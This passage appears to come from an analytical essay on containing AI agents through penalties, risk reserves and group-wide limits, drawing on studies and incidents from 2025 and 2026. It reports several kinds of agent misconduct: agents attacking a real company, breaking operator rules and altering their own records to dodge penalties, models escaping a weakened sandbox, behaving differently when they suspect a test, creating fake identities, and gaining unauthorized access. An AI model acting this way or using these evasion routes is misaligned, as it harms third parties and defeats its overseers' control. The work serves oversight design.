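The agents weighed gains and losses roughly as the deterrence condition assumes, except that many counted benefits to others as part of *G*. Some volunteered for experiments whose results would arrive only after their own runs had ended. The threat of losing future authority does little to deter such an agent, especially near the end of its run.

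It isn't clear how general this willingness to sacrifice is. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain their willingness. Agents without that training might be more protective of their own tasks.

### What running out does to risk-taking

An agent that has nearly run out of resources may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, model an agent whose budget rises after good outcomes and falls after bad ones. The agent has to stop when its budget reaches zero, so it cannot lose more than it had, much like an oil company that cannot pay for all the damage it causes.

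In the example, an AI assistant's budget is the user's remaining patience. The assistant can ask a vague question, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one. The last two columns show the average change in the budget, first if the assistant bears every loss in full and then if it has only 10 points to lose.

| Response | Possible outcomes | Full losses | 10 points left |
|---|---|---|---|
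| Vague question | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

With 10 points and one response left, the assistant does best by giving the extreme answer, even though the moderate one is better for the user. Increasing the worst loss from 100 to 1,000 would not change this, because the assistant would still lose only its 10 points.

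If many responses remain, a small budget has the opposite effect. The assistant would lose all its later gains if it ran out early, so it asks safe, vague questions. With a large enough budget, it gives the moderate answer. A small budget can make the same agent reckless or timid, depending on how long it expects to continue.

Since the agent can ignore part of a large penalty, Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend rewarding a safe alternative. They prove that a large enough reward can rule out a bad outcome if some other action shares no possible outcomes with the action that causes it. In the example, a bonus of more than 8 points for the vague question would make the assistant prefer it to the extreme answer. But the assistant would then also ask vague questions when the user needed a real answer.

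The gamble depends on charging the agent after the outcome. Chen's risk reserve charges the agent beforehand, so an agent with little reserve left can't gamble this way unless the charge is too low.

### A one-dollar test on five models

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave five language models an imaginary dollar and a choice of two coins. The silver coin always paid $1, and the golden coin was equally likely to win or lose $10. The game ended early if the money ran out. The models had to choose a coin for the first round.

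With three rounds, a player who starts with the golden coin and then plays as well as possible finishes with $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds, starting with silver is better, averaging $11 compared with $10 for gold.

In the three-round game, three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the golden coin when they had time to think, but silver when told to think as little as possible. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose silver. In the ten-round game, all five models chose silver.

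This suggests that better reasoning helps a model notice when it can pass a loss to somebody else. But Jarne Ornia and colleagues present the test only as an illustration, and the models are much weaker than those of late 2026. The prompt also told the models to maximize their expected returns, so the test measured whether they could find the best strategy. It is little evidence of whether an agent would mind losing real money or permissions.

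A better experiment would give agents realistic work and randomly assign some of them a charge for drastic actions. Every group should see the same warnings. Researchers would also have to count the proper actions that agents failed to take, because an agent can avoid every charge by doing nothing.

### One limit for the whole group

The July incident shows why an operator can't set limits for one agent at a time. In the first section's example, a limit of three deletions capped the loss at $30,000. If 1,200 agents each have that limit, together they can destroy $36 million worth of data. Even if each agent is allowed only one drastic action, the group can take 1,200.

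The number of agents matters even if they never communicate. If each has a 0.1% chance of doing something drastic, and the chances are independent, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 will. Communication raises the risk, because the other agents can use what one discovers. In July, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed a weakness in Hugging Face's systems.

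The host should therefore keep one count for all agents under common control. If the whole group shares three deletions, the maximum loss stays at $30,000, and nobody has to find out whether the agents are cooperating. A shared count also helps stop agents from avoiding use of the reserve by splitting coupons among themselves. Chen's rules use none of the reserve for the first $50 of coupons, so 1,200 agents with separate totals could give away $60,000 without drawing on it.

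With a shared limit, one faulty agent can use up the allowance that the others need, so the operator may want a smaller limit on each agent as well. The host also has to know which agents belong together. That was easy in July because OpenAI had launched them all, but agents from different companies could also cooperate. The service that holds the data could handle this by limiting total deletions per day, regardless of who requests them.

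A shared allowance alone would not have stopped the attack either, because it covers only actions that go through the operator's checkpoint, and the agents were using routes that OpenAI had not intended them to have.

The operator can't rely on the agents to limit themselves either. According to METR, the July agents developed their own rules, including ways to pause shared work or veto a proposal. They often followed these rules sensibly, even while knowingly breaking OpenAI's. But one agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied.

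### Three percent in a weakened sandbox

Anthropic has tested whether its models stay within a boundary they can cross. It put them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, and measured how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

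The drop from 39% to 3.1% suggests that developers can greatly reduce this behavior, but 3.1% is still high for an operator with many agents. If 1,200 agents each faced one such scenario, about 37 would reach outside the sandbox. Agents presumably face fewer temptations in ordinary work than in these tests, so the rate in normal use could be much lower.

It could also be higher, because Mythos 5.2 says it suspects a test more often than other recent Claude models do. In separate audits, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5.

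Suppose a model reaches outside the sandbox only when it does not suspect a test, and its measured rate of doing so is 3.1% across all scenarios. If it suspects a test in 43% of scenarios, it reaches outside the sandbox in 5.4% of the rest. If it suspects a test in 90% of scenarios, that figure is 31%. The same measured rate could therefore come from a fairly careful model or from one that is careful mainly when it suspects a test.

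A model that suspects it is in a simulation could also become less careful, since breaking things there does no harm. The post reasonably argues that Anthropic has barely estimated the size or direction of the effect of this suspicion. The July agents believed a program would score their work, and they attacked a real company anyway.

### Error, indifference and avoidance

An agent can take a forbidden action by mistake, because it doesn't mind the cost, or because it expects to escape it. These causes need different remedies.

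Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models mistakenly gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Penalizing an agent for real harm does little in this situation, because an agent that believes the instructions sees no real harm to avoid. A side-effect penalty built into the agent's goal fails for the same reason if the agent applies it only to the real world. A limit still works if it is in place, but here the isolation that should have acted as one was missing, and nobody had noticed.

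Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed one of the four incidents. That incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic identified it in August. By then, a deposit held for one month would already have been returned.

Indifference is harder to demonstrate, because an observer has to know that the agent understood the cost. In *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, Arghire (2026) reports that Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic called the behavior severe. This suggests indifference to harm, but it doesn't show how Mythos 5 would have treated a loss of its own. The volunteers in July are better evidence of that, since some of them considered their own prospects and decided they had little left to lose.

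Deposits, risk points and rationed overrides don't deter an indifferent agent, although any cap they set still holds.

An agent can deliberately avoid a charge if it can change the evidence the charge depends on. The July agents treated the penalty as an obstacle and tried to alter their own records. An agent can also use fake identities to get around a limit on each account, or a system that exposes a user's key but lets the same user register another. Designs are more robust when their evidence comes from outside the agent's own records. An agent can't erase a bank's receipt by editing its own log, or withdraw two contradictory signatures that other computers have already received. But an agent that looks for ways around a charge may also look for gaps in a limit.

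An operator could try to tell these explanations apart by changing one condition at a time. If telling the agent that the system is real stops the behavior, the behavior was probably a mistake. If a much larger charge makes no difference to an agent that understands it, the agent probably doesn't care about the charge or expects to escape it. Telling the agent that nobody will check the logs could help distinguish these two cases, because an agent that had been holding back for fear of detection would then behave worse. However, an agent that suspects it is being tested may not believe what the operator says.
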